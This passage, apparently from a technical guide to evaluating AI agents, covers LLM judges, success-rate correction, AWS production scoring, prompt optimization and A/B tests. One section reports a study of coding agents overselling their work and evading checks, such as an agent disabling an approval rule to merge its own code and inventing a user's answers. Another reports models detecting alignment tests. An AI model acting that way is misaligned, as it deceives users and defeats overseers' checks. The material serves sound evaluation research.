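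A judge with this tendency could blame an agent for failing at an impossible task. But a cheaper judge may be enough for most purposes. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $250 to judge all the tasks, and its estimates of how much of each task the agent had completed were off by an average of 7 percentage points. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $15 and was off by about 10 points.

### Longer sessions and other biases

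*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several known biases in judges of written answers: they favor the first of two options, longer answers, text from their own model family and confident statements. A developer who uses a judge to compare two sessions can reduce the effect of position by running the comparison in both orders.

It is less clear whether judges also prefer longer sessions. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) includes a test for this, which appends repeated steps to a correct session and asks a judge to choose between the original and the padded version. Since the padding adds nothing, any preference for the padded version is a bias towards length. Eight other changes, such as an invented tool call or a corrupted input, test whether the judge notices real faults.

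However, KC measured only written answers. Qwen2.5 7B chose an answer padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of comparisons in English and 25% in Hindi. When the two answers swapped places, it gave the same verdict in 67% of Hindi comparisons and 48% of Swahili ones. These results come from one small model and ten original answers per language, so they can't establish how judges treat long sessions.

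Studies that tested judges on agents' sessions disagree about the effect of session length. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that judges became less accurate as sessions grew longer. It also reports an "effort bias", in which judges treated irrelevant tool calls as a sign of helpfulness, and found that judges rewarded agents for repeating a failed call unchanged. *TrajBias*, by He, tested seven judge models on programming sessions and found that length had no effect on scores. The judges penalised sessions in which the agent made an error and recovered, and they punished late errors more than identical early ones.

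Differences in tasks and scoring methods may explain the conflict, but a developer can't assume that either result applies to her judge. She can run KC's test on her own sessions by adding a harmless second lookup of the order to some of them and checking whether the scores change.

### Can AI write the evaluators?

The judges described so far apply criteria that come from researchers or from the judge's own prompt. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues at AWS, 2026) tests whether AI can both choose what to measure and write the code to measure it. Its benchmark has 20 agents, each with test scenarios and two evaluation requests, one general and one specific.

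Ordinary coding assistants wrote poor evaluations. They typically produced more than 12 measures per agent, many of which tracked things like response time instead of whether the agent had done its job. Some planned to assess meaning carefully but then wrote code that only counted keywords. Zhou and colleagues built EvalAgent, which gives the assistant written procedures, code templates and current documentation. With EvalAgent, Eval@1, the share of evaluations that ran at the first attempt and produced meaningful results, rose from 17.5% to 65%. Three experts who compared the evaluations without knowing their origin preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of cases.

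Eval@1 rules out some empty evaluations, such as code that gives every session the same score. But an evaluation can run, produce varied scores and still pass the wrong sessions. Neither Eval@1 nor the experts' preference measures how often the verdicts are right.

Rosset and colleagues tested that more directly. They had an AI research agent design a judge for computer tasks, then measured the judge's agreement with human labels. Kappa levelled off at around 0.55 after about a day, while a human expert's judge had reached about 0.7 after three weeks. The agent mostly made small, cautious edits and missed the larger design ideas. But when it started from the expert's finished judge, it improved that judge. AI therefore seems more useful for refining a sound evaluator than for inventing one, at least with the models in these two studies.

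### From the judge's pass rate to the true success rate

Even an accurate judge gives a distorted success rate. Let *p* be the true share of good sessions. Let the true positive rate (TPR, called recall in the first table) be the share of good sessions that the judge passes, and let the false positive rate (FPR) be the share of bad sessions that it passes.

Out of all sessions, a share *p* are good, and the judge passes TPR of those. The remaining 1 − *p* are bad, and the judge passes FPR of those. Adding the two gives:

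observed success = *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR

For the judge in the first table, TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.2. Suppose a new prompt raises the agent's true success rate from 70% to 75%:

- Before: 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 69%
- After: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5%

The agent has improved by 5 points, but the judge reports only 3.5. Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed success = FPR + *p* · (TPR − FPR)

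Every change in *p* shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR, here 0.7. A smaller visible change also takes more sessions to detect.

A judge's errors can make an improvement look much smaller than it is. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge written feedback on 366 faulty school programs. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. With a judge whose true positive rate is 0.96 and false positive rate is 0.75, a 5-point improvement would appear as about 1 point, and an agent that always fails would appear to succeed 75% of the time.

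### Calibrating a judge on human labels

If the developer knows the two rates, she can solve the formula for the true success rate:

*p* = (observed success − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the example above, (0.69 − 0.2) / 0.7 gives back 70%, and (0.725 − 0.2) / 0.7 gives 75%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes TPR is higher than FPR, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

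To estimate the rates, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of, say, 200 sessions that she did not use to write or improve the judge's prompt.
2. Have people score them without seeing the judge's verdicts, ideally with two people per session and a discussion when they disagree.
3. Run the judge on the same sessions with the model, prompt and input that it will use later.
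4. Divide the number of good sessions the judge passed by the number of good sessions to get TPR, and do the same with the bad sessions to get FPR.

If people pass 140 sessions and the judge passes 126 of those, TPR is 0.9. If the judge also passes 12 of the 60 sessions that people fail, FPR is 0.2. With only 60 failed sessions, though, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3. If the observed success rate is 69%, that range alone puts the corrected rate between 65% and 74%. The problem is worse when failures are rare, since a random sample may contain only a handful. Planting faults can supply more failures, but a judge may find planted faults easier to detect than natural ones, as Mohammadi's real agent shows.

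Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares this correction with another method, PPI++, that relies more on the human scores. It starts with the success rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's pass rate differs between that sample and all sessions:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + *λ* · (judge's pass rate on all sessions − judge's pass rate in the sample)

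The weight *λ* depends on how good the judge is. In the example, people pass 70% of the sample and the judge passes 69%. If the judge passes 72% of all sessions and *λ* is 0.7, the estimate is about 72%. When the judge is poor, *λ* approaches zero and the estimate comes almost entirely from the human labels. The older correction divides by a number close to zero in that case, which can turn a small error into a large one.

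### When the error rates differ between versions

A correction calibrated on one version of the agent works for later versions only if the judge's true and false positive rates stay the same.

Suppose a new version of the refund agent succeeds in 70% of sessions, like the old one, but describes its failures more reassuringly, so the judge now passes 40% of bad sessions instead of 20%. The observed success rate rises from 69% to 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 75%. Correcting it with the judge's old rates gives (0.75 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 79%. The correction increases the false improvement from 6 points to nearly 9 because it divides the error by 0.7.

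Fiedler found a more extreme case with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points better. The judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, with a TPR − FPR of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. The table shows the estimates of Gemma 3's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
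|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one shared set of labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected separately for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separately for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction made the error far larger, though the result still looked certain. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overestimated its lead. The verdicts were on single answers rather than agents' sessions, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

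Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each version, with its uncertainty, and checking whether the difference between versions is close to zero. That check can miss a judge becoming more lenient towards the new version. If both rates rise by 0.1, TPR − FPR doesn't change, but the observed success rate rises by 10 points with no improvement in the agent. The developer should therefore compare the two rates separately, using human labels for sessions from both versions. If the judge is poor on either version, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable estimate.

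## Scoring live and recorded sessions in production

After release, real customers' requests replace the test tasks, and the developer has to decide which sessions to score. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 sessions a day. Running a strong judge on all of them may cost too much, so she could score a sample of live sessions as they end and score recorded ones later when something looks wrong.

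### From a customer's message to an alarm

In AWS's online evaluation, the agent writes its spans to a log, and the service monitors the log for sessions to score. The main settings, listed in AWS's *Create online evaluation*, are a sampling percentage (10% by default), up to five filters and up to ten evaluators. In AWS's Python toolkit, a sampling rate of 1.0 means 1% of sessions, not all of them.

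Suppose the kettle's owner writes at 10:00 and her session is in the sample. The agent verifies her identity, issues the refund at 10:04 and receives no further messages. She may have left or still be typing, so the service waits for 15 minutes of inactivity, the default. At 10:19 it treats the session as complete and sends the record to the evaluators.

If the agent asks for a photo of the broken kettle and the customer takes 20 minutes to find her phone, the waiting time may run out and the service would then score an unfinished session, which would probably fail on Goal Success Rate. A longer wait avoids this but delays the score. AWS's console allows up to 60 minutes, while AWS's *OnlineEvaluationConfig*, a reference page for developers who configure the service in code, lists a maximum of 24 hours. An hour would suit a chat window, but an agent that answers email may need the full 24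 hours.

The scores then appear on an AWS dashboard, which shows results for sessions, traces and spans and charts each evaluator's scores over time. A developer can start with a low-scoring session and find the tool call that went wrong. She can also set an alarm that goes off when a score crosses a fixed threshold, or have the service detect unusual values without a fixed threshold.

### On-demand and batch evaluation

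If a customer complains about last Tuesday's refund, the developer can send that session's spans to an evaluator and get the result straight away. AWS calls this on-demand evaluation. If she wants to know how the agent did over all of last week, she can start a batch job, and the service finds the sessions, scores them and reports the averages. The table is based on AWS's *Batch evaluation*, with uses taken from *Evaluation types*.

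| | Online | On-demand | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Runs continuously once switched on | A developer, who waits for the result | A developer, who collects the results later |
| Which sessions | Live sessions that match the sampling rules and filters | One session, or chosen traces and tool calls within it | Many recorded sessions, chosen by time or identifier |
| References | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
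| Typical use | Noticing a decline | Investigating a complaint, trying out a new evaluator | Measuring a baseline, comparing results before and after a change |

A batch job scores at most 500 sessions. If the service finds more, it takes the 500 most recent and ignores the rest, according to AWS's *Understanding results and output*. At 1,000 sessions a day, a job meant to cover last week would cover only about the last 12 hours of it. The developer could avoid this by drawing session identifiers at random from the whole week. According to AWS's *Start batch evaluation*, she can also reuse the sessions that online evaluation has already sampled. With a 10% sample, five days would yield about 500 sessions, which would just fit in one job.

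Sessions that an evaluator fails to score can also distort the average. In one of AWS's sample results, the service found 50 sessions, scored 47 and reported a goal success rate of 72%. The true rate would be 68% if the other three all failed and 74% if they all succeeded. AWS lists malformed spans as a common cause of these scoring errors. An agent that crashed partway through a session might well produce malformed spans, so the unscored sessions may have gone worse than the rest.

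### From a failed session to a test with a reference

Live sessions normally have no reference answer because nobody knew beforehand what the customer would ask. A reviewer could work out the right result afterwards from the order, the policy and the payment history, but that might take ten minutes per session. The shop could do this for a few failures, but not for 1,000 sessions a day.

Suppose the agent paid a refund to a stranger who knew an order number. An employee reads the session and writes the assertion "The agent declines the refund after the identity check fails." The developer can attach this assertion to the recorded session and score the session again in a batch job. The session should now fail. If it passes, the assertion is unclear or the judge failed to detect the fault.

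Rescoring a recorded session tests only the evaluator, because the agent's actions in the record can't change. To test the agent, the developer turns the session into a test scenario and runs the agent's current version on it. She should also add a scenario in which the real buyer asks for the same refund, because an agent that refused everyone would pass the first one.

### What a 10% sample can show

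Suppose the agent skips the identity check in 0.5% of sessions, about five a day. A 10% sample contains 100 sessions, and each has a 99.5% chance of being free of the fault. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty session is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

After six days the chance is about 95%, but by then the agent will have skipped the check about 30 times. If the developer's judge catches only half of the faulty sessions it scores, the chance of detecting the fault on the first day falls to about 22%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch rare, serious faults. The shop should run its code check for the identity rule on every session and keep the sample for questions that need a judge.

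A sample is better for estimating averages. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the sample's success rate and the true one, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true success rate and *n* is the number of scored sessions. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, 100 scored sessions give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. If a team scores 100 sessions a day, its chart will show a success rate between 72% and 88% on about 19 days out of 20, even if nothing has changed.

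If the developer set an alarm to go off whenever the daily average fell below 75%, she would get a false alarm about once every 11 days. With a threshold of 70%, she would get only about two false alarms a year, but if the true rate fell to 75%, the alarm would go off on only one day in ten. Comparing whole weeks works better. With 700 scored sessions in each week, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a 5-point fall would usually stand out.

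These figures cover only the luck of the draw. A larger sample doesn't correct the judge's own errors.

### What filters gain and distort

Filters let the developer spend her budget on the sessions that matter most. According to AWS's *Rule*, they select by the properties of a trace, so she could record the type of request as a property and filter on it. If 100 of the 1,000 daily sessions involve a refund, scoring those 100 costs about as much as scoring a 10% random sample, but it includes all five of the day's faulty refunds. The random sample would include one every two days on average.

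Scoring only a filtered set of sessions biases the average success rate. Suppose refund sessions make up 10% of all sessions, and the agent succeeds in 60% of them and 82% of the others. Its overall success rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 82%, or about 80%, but a chart of only the refund sessions would show 60%. A manager who compared it with last month's chart, drawn from a random sample, would think the agent had become much worse.

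The developer can score both a filtered set of sessions to find faults and a small random sample to estimate the average. To combine them, she has to weight each type of session by its share of the traffic, as in the calculation above. Filtering for sessions in which the customer complained helps her find problems, but it excludes customers who left without complaining.

### Why a score falls

Suppose the average goal success rate falls from 80% to 72% over a month, with enough sessions to rule out chance. The agent may have become worse, but there are other explanations:

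| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A new prompt or model | Rerun the same test tasks, or compare the two versions in an A/B test |
| Its users | A bad batch of kettles brings in more refund requests | Compare scores within each type of request |
| Its tools | The payment system times out more often | Count the errors recorded in tool spans |
| The evaluator | AWS updates a built-in judge | Score a fixed set of old sessions again |

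An agent's behavior can also change even if its developer changes nothing. In 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers for some users.

A change in what users ask for can shift the overall success rate even when the agent performs as before on each type of request. If refunds rise from 10% to 30% of sessions, for example, the rate falls from about 80% to 75%. A developer who saw only the total might rewrite a prompt that was working. AWS's *AgentCore insights* describes a preview feature that helps diagnose such drops. It groups sessions by what users wanted and how the agent approached the task, and traces failures to particular spans. The groups come from automatic analysis, so it's worth reading a few sessions from each before acting on them.

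Changes in the evaluator are the easiest to overlook because they look exactly like changes in the agent. AWS plans to keep improving its built-in evaluators. To detect such changes, the developer can rescore the same 200 old sessions in a batch job every month.

Suppose the judge passed 160 of the 200 sessions in October and 146 in November, with 18 sessions going from pass to fail and four from fail to pass. The pass rate fell by 7 percentage points. Because both runs scored the same sessions, the standard error of that change is about 2.3 points, compared with 4.2 for two separate samples. The fall is therefore clear, though it would be ambiguous if the samples were separate.

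Running the October job twice on the same day shows how many verdicts change even with an identical judge. If eight change, split evenly between the two directions, then 22 changes mostly in one direction suggest a stricter judge. Most of the fall from 80% to 72% would then come from the change in judge, and the developer could make the two months comparable by rescoring October's live sample with the new one.

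A custom evaluator gives the user more control. Anyone who wants to change a locked evaluator has to copy it, which keeps the old and new scores separate. The set of old sessions still needs refreshing now and then, because it can't be used to check how a changed judge handles requests that customers have only recently begun to make.

### A small judge for every session

Companies would not need to sample sessions if judges were cheap enough to run on all of them. *Introducing LangSmith Tuned Evaluators, starting with Perceived Error* (Broekhuizen, Karkhanis and Trivedy, 2026) describes LangChain's attempt to build such a judge, a small model trained solely to detect whether the user seemed to think the agent had made a mistake. Signs include a correction, a repeated request or a rejected action. The judge runs after activity in a conversation stops and returns a result, with an explanation,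 within 12 hours.

LangChain says the judge costs 82% less than a frontier model, and up to 98% less for some early customers. Suppose a company spends $100 a day to have a frontier model score 10% of its sessions. Scoring every session with the small judge would cost $180 a day at 82% less, or $20 at 98% less, so whether the company can stop sampling without raising its budget depends on which figure applies to its conversations. LangChain still offers filters and sampling.

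The company also claims that the judge was more accurate than every frontier model in its benchmark. The launch announcement gives no accuracy figures, but LangChain's *Building a 100x Cheaper Trace Judge with Fireworks* (2026), published two months earlier, reports some. LangChain and Fireworks, a company that trains and runs models for others, trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 on 707 conversations with an agent that answers questions about LangChain's software. They tested it on other conversations with the same agent and on conversations from Fleet, a tool for building agents. The first row of the table, added here for comparison, is a judge that never reports an error.

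| Judge | Documentation agent (178 conversations) | Fleet (184 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | about 76% | about 82% |
| Qwen before training | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen after training | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% | 89.1% |

Training clearly helped, and the improvement carried over to an agent that the model had not seen, but GPT-5.5 was more accurate on the first set. On Fleet, the trained model got 167 conversations right, Claude Opus 166 and GPT-5.5 164, which is too close to rank them. The results support the claim that the trained model is about as good as a frontier model and costs much less, at least on LangChain's own products.

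The labels are another weakness. LangChain used a panel of models to label the cases, sent those the panel disagreed on to a second panel, and asked people only about the cases that remained. Accuracy here therefore mostly measures agreement with other models, which may make the same mistakes as the judge.

Even a perfect version of the judge would miss some of the shop's worst failures, because it relies on the user's reaction and LangChain removed all tool calls from its training data. A stranger who gets a refund without an identity check has no reason to complain, so the judge would miss that error, and it could flag a correct refusal because the stranger protested. The judge also needs at least two exchanges, so it skips customers who leave after one bad answer. LangChain suggests using the results to find conversations worth investigating, which is a better use than treating the share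 of flagged conversations as the agent's failure rate.

### A batch study of coding agents

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows what a batch evaluation can find in real sessions and how much work it takes. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examined 8,600 of programmers' sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from the lab's own work.

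The researchers looked for two kinds of agent behaviour. "Overselling" means making the work sound more complete or better tested than the record supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a test that blocks the agent.

They wrote a long rubric for each behaviour. Under the overselling rubric, the judge collects the agent's claims, searches the record for evidence on each and decides whether a reasonable user would be misled. For example, if the agent says the tests passed and the record contains no test run, the claim counts as overselling. Mohammadi's step-checking judge mostly left out the first step, collecting the agent's claims, when it missed invented promises.

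The judge, Claude Opus 5, then reported whether the behaviour was present, whether that decision was a close call and whether the case was severe. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product. In one severe case, the agent removed a setting that required another person's approval, merged its own code into the main version and then restored the setting. In another, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers, and the agent invented the user's decisions and recorded them.

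Transluce took particular care to avoid false accusations of severe misconduct. The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions and rewrote them, then gave cases judged severe to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had to write the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. People read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. This care is necessary because the behaviour is rare. If 2% of sessions are truly severe, a judge that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others will be wrong in about a third of its flags.

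| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Transluce's summary gives a severe rate of around 2% for each behaviour, but that figure covers only SWE-chat. The rate across both sources is about 1%. The study can't explain the large gap between the two columns, because the users, tasks and rules all differed. Neither column necessarily describes the agents at another company.

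One user also accounted for 41 of the severe monitor evasion cases in SWE-chat, almost half the total. That user's projects had detailed review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. Without those cases, the rate would be a little over 1%. But many sessions involved no review, and therefore no chance of evasion, so the rate among sessions with review must be higher than the overall rate.

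The sceptical second check could remove false alarms but not find severe cases the judge had missed. Transluce found omissions especially hard to detect, because proving that an agent never started a required review means reading the entire session. The judge often couldn't assess how much a skipped test mattered because the records didn't include the full program. Some users also seemed content to let the agent bypass the rules.

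In the study, the judge found overselling in 62% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.7. These figures aren't enough to compare the models, because each comes from fewer than 50 sessions and people chose the models for different tasks. A fair comparison would give both models the same tasks, which recorded sessions don't allow.

### Models that suspect a test

Transluce used real sessions partly to avoid models recognising a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, according to its pre-release testing, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026).

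A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that suspicion. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2's internal activity, it found signs that suspicion of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audited sessions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes this figure from Anthropic's system card. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

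In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six behaved worse in the tests, even though a model might be expected to behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

Their explanation is that the model's guess about what a test measures matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested. Telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured raised their scores substantially when the description was correct and lowered them when it was wrong. A refund agent serving real customers would not make such guesses, but in a test it might pay the stranger if it thinks the test measures helpfulness, or refuse the real buyer if it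 thinks the test measures fraud prevention.

Tests can also be unrepresentative because developers often build them from past failures, which makes them harder than ordinary traffic, or because a simulated customer may be more patient than a real one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits designed to provoke bad behaviour.

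The developer can measure part of the gap between testing and production for her own agent with checks that need no reference answer. Suppose the agent skips the identity check in 0.1% of test refunds and 5% of live ones. Her test customers probably lack whatever leads the agent to skip it, and the failed live sessions are the best place to look for the cause.

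## Automatic prompt changes and the A/B tests that check them

When an agent scores poorly, a developer usually reads the failed sessions and rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives with every request. A rewrite that fixes one kind of failure can easily cause another, so developers have to compare each new version with the old one. In 2026 Amazon added a tool to AgentCore that uses a language model to propose new wording, and another that runs A/B tests, which split live sessions at random between the old and new versions. Both tools left preview on 17 June, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026).

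### From failed sessions to a new prompt

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 72% of sessions. In many of the others, it looks up the order, agrees that the kettle arrived broken and then ends its reply without offering anything. The developer asks AWS's service for a recommendation. She supplies the current prompt and a set of recorded sessions, such as last week's, which she can filter for low scores (AWS, *Recommendations*). She must also choose exactly one evaluator as the target (AWS, *Start a system prompt recommendation*).

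A language model then looks for patterns in the failures and writes a new prompt meant to raise the target evaluator's score. The service returns the new prompt with an explanation of what changed and why. In this example, the prompt might add: "Once you have confirmed a fault, offer a refund or a replacement and carry out the customer's choice."

The service can also rewrite tool descriptions, which helps when an agent confuses its tools. In an example from AWS's *Run an A/B test with configuration bundles*, the original description of a returns tool says only that it initiates a return. The new description adds that the agent should use the tool only when the customer explicitly asks for a return or exchange, not for questions about an order's status.

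The choice of evaluator largely determines the new prompt because, as AWS warns, the service pushes the prompt towards whatever the evaluator scores highly. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 sessions are correct refusals of strangers, and the developer chooses Goal Success Rate without assertions. The evaluator may count all 20 as failures because the strangers didn't get what they wanted. If she filters for low scores, the model receives those sessions as examples of what to fix. A prompt that dropped the identity check would turn them into successes and raise the score by 2 percentage points. She could avoid this by writing a custom evaluator that counts a justified refusal as a success.

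### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

AWS doesn't name the algorithm behind its recommendations. One method with published details is GEPA (short for "Genetic-Pareto"), a program that improves prompts by having a language model read records of what went wrong (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It rewrites only the prompts and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

It needs a set of tasks and a way to score them. It divides the tasks into a feedback set, from which the language model learns, and a validation set, which it uses only to compare prompts. It then works as follows:

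1. Choose a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the original.
2. Run the system with that prompt on a few feedback tasks. Record its reasoning, tool calls and scores, along with any explanation from the scoring program, such as an error message.
3. Give the prompt and these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks, and discard it if the average score hasn't improved.
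5. Otherwise, run it on every validation task and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat until the budget of runs is spent, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation tasks.

In step 1, GEPA sometimes chooses a prompt that doesn't have the best average. Suppose prompt A solves validation tasks 1 and 2, prompt B solves only task 3, and prompt C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It keeps B, because no other prompt solves task 3. It then picks A with a probability of two thirds and B with one third, because A is best on two tasks and B on one. On four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always continuing from the prompt with the best average.

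Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks covering mathematics, question answering, fact checking, following instructions and protecting private data. The table shows average scores. MIPROv2 is an earlier program for improving prompts, and GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model itself.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2% | 53.0% |
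| GRPO | 48.9% | – |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8% | 58.7% |
| GEPA | 54.9% | 65.2% |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark. GEPA used about 3,900 on average, most of them to score prompts on the validation tasks. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored 32% on a set of competition mathematics problems, below GRPO's 38%, and gained less than 2 points on the instruction-following test.

The new prompts mostly contain general advice. One benchmark requires a system to search for documents twice, and the original prompt for the second search was a single line. GEPA's version tells the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

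These results show that a language model can use records of failures to raise a score. Most of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so a higher score usually meant better work. A higher score from a judge on a refund conversation is a less reliable sign of better work.

### Fixed versions and a first test

The developer can store the new prompt in a configuration bundle, which AWS's *How it works* defines as a numbered, uneditable snapshot of the agent's settings, including its prompt, model and tool descriptions. The agent reads its settings from the bundle when a request arrives, so she can change the prompt without releasing new code. If version 8 causes trouble, she can return to version 7 exactly as it ran before. Bundles are optional, and changing the agent's code requires deploying a second copy of the agent.

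She then runs the new version on a set of test tasks in a batch evaluation, which can reveal obvious faults before customers encounter them. These tasks should not come from the sessions that the service used to write the prompt, because those sessions are no longer an independent test. A developer can easily break this rule by accident, since AWS allows the sessions from a finished batch evaluation to be reused as the source for a new prompt.

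If the new version passes, the customer tries it on live sessions. The service doesn't release any recommendation without their approval, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026).

### Microsoft's Agent Optimizer and Datadog's Online Experiments

Microsoft's Foundry platform has a similar tool, Agent Optimizer. It can rewrite an agent's instructions, skills and tool descriptions, and try different models. It uses one language model to write the candidate versions and another to score them.

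A Microsoft guide published in November 2026 describes a full cycle for optimizing an agent, which starts on a schedule or after an alarm. The developer first rules out other causes of a low score, such as a failing tool. The system then samples recent traces, people check the expected results, and Agent Optimizer searches for a better configuration using training and validation tasks. An engineer reviews the proposed change, which must then pass a third set of tasks that the optimizer has not used.

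This third set is necessary because the top score among many candidates is partly due to luck. Suppose ten candidates all have a true success rate of 72%, and the developer tests each on its own 100 tasks. The highest score will average about 79%. Running all ten on the same tasks reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Microsoft notes that later candidates tend to score higher, and some of that rise may be due to the same kind of luck. Its estimated running times are for datasets of only 3 to 10 tasks, and with ten tasks, one more success raises the score by 10 points.

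Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, concentrates on the live test. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reported in November that Datadog's new Online Experiments let engineers compare versions of an agent on real traffic. The feature is still in preview for agents. According to Datadog's *Experiments*, developers can compare the versions by estimated cost, the amount of text processed or results from their own evaluators.

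| | AWS | Microsoft | Datadog |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service can rewrite | System prompt, tool descriptions | Instructions, skills, tool descriptions, choice of model | Nothing; the developer supplies both versions |
| Test before release | Batch evaluation on a dataset | Validation tasks, then a separate set | Offline experiments on a dataset |
| Live comparison | Random split by session | Gradual release, with routing that the customer's team supplies | Random split, usually by user |

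### Splitting live sessions

If a developer released the new prompt on Monday and compared this week's scores with last week's, a bad batch of kettles could make the prompt look worse than it is. An A/B test avoids this by running both versions at the same time. AWS's *A/B testing* describes a gateway that receives every request before the agent does. The gateway uses each session's identifier to assign the session to the current version (the control) or the changed one (the treatment). Online evaluation scores the finished sessions, and the service compares the two versions' average scores.

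Every request in a session goes to the same version of the prompt. Suppose the old prompt tells the agent to verify the customer just before a refund, while the new one tells it to verify her at the start of the conversation. If the old version handled the first message and the new version handled the second, the agent might never verify her. The session's score also couldn't be used to compare the versions, because both would have affected it.

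AWS assigns versions by session, so a customer who returns the next day may get the other version. A stranger refused by the stricter version could keep opening sessions until the more lenient one pays. Both versions would then receive some of the same people, and the treatment's results would depend partly on what the control did. Datadog usually assigns versions by user, so a customer gets the same one across sessions and devices. This works better when people come back with the same problem, as long as the shop can recognise them.

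The developer also chooses how much traffic each version gets. AWS's example sends 80% of sessions to the control and 20% to the treatment. This exposes fewer customers to an untested prompt, but the smaller treatment group makes the measured difference less precise.

### Reading the result

Suppose each version handles 2,570 sessions, and the judge passes 70.4% of the control's and 73.9% of the treatment's. The difference is 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.25 points.

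A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, here from 1 to 6 points. If the developer repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference in the judge's pass rate. The interval is more useful than the single figure because she may not want to switch prompts for a gain of 1 point.

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the two versions had the same true pass rate. Here it is about 0.005, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. AWS's *Run an A/B test with target-based routing* describes the p-value as the "probability the observed difference is due to chance", but that is a different quantity, which also depends on how often new prompts really help.

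Suppose a developer tests 100 prompts, of which 20 are real improvements and 80 make no difference. If her tests detect 80% of real improvements, she will find 16 of them. At the 5% significance level, about four of the other 80 will give a significant result, two that look better and two that look worse. She will have about 18 apparent winners, of which two, or 11%, are no better than the old prompt.

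Using several evaluators raises the chance of a false positive. If a developer checks five independent evaluators at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference between identical versions is about 23%. Datadog's *Analysis Methods* includes an optional correction for this. A simpler precaution is to decide before the test which evaluator will determine the winner.

### How many sessions a test needs

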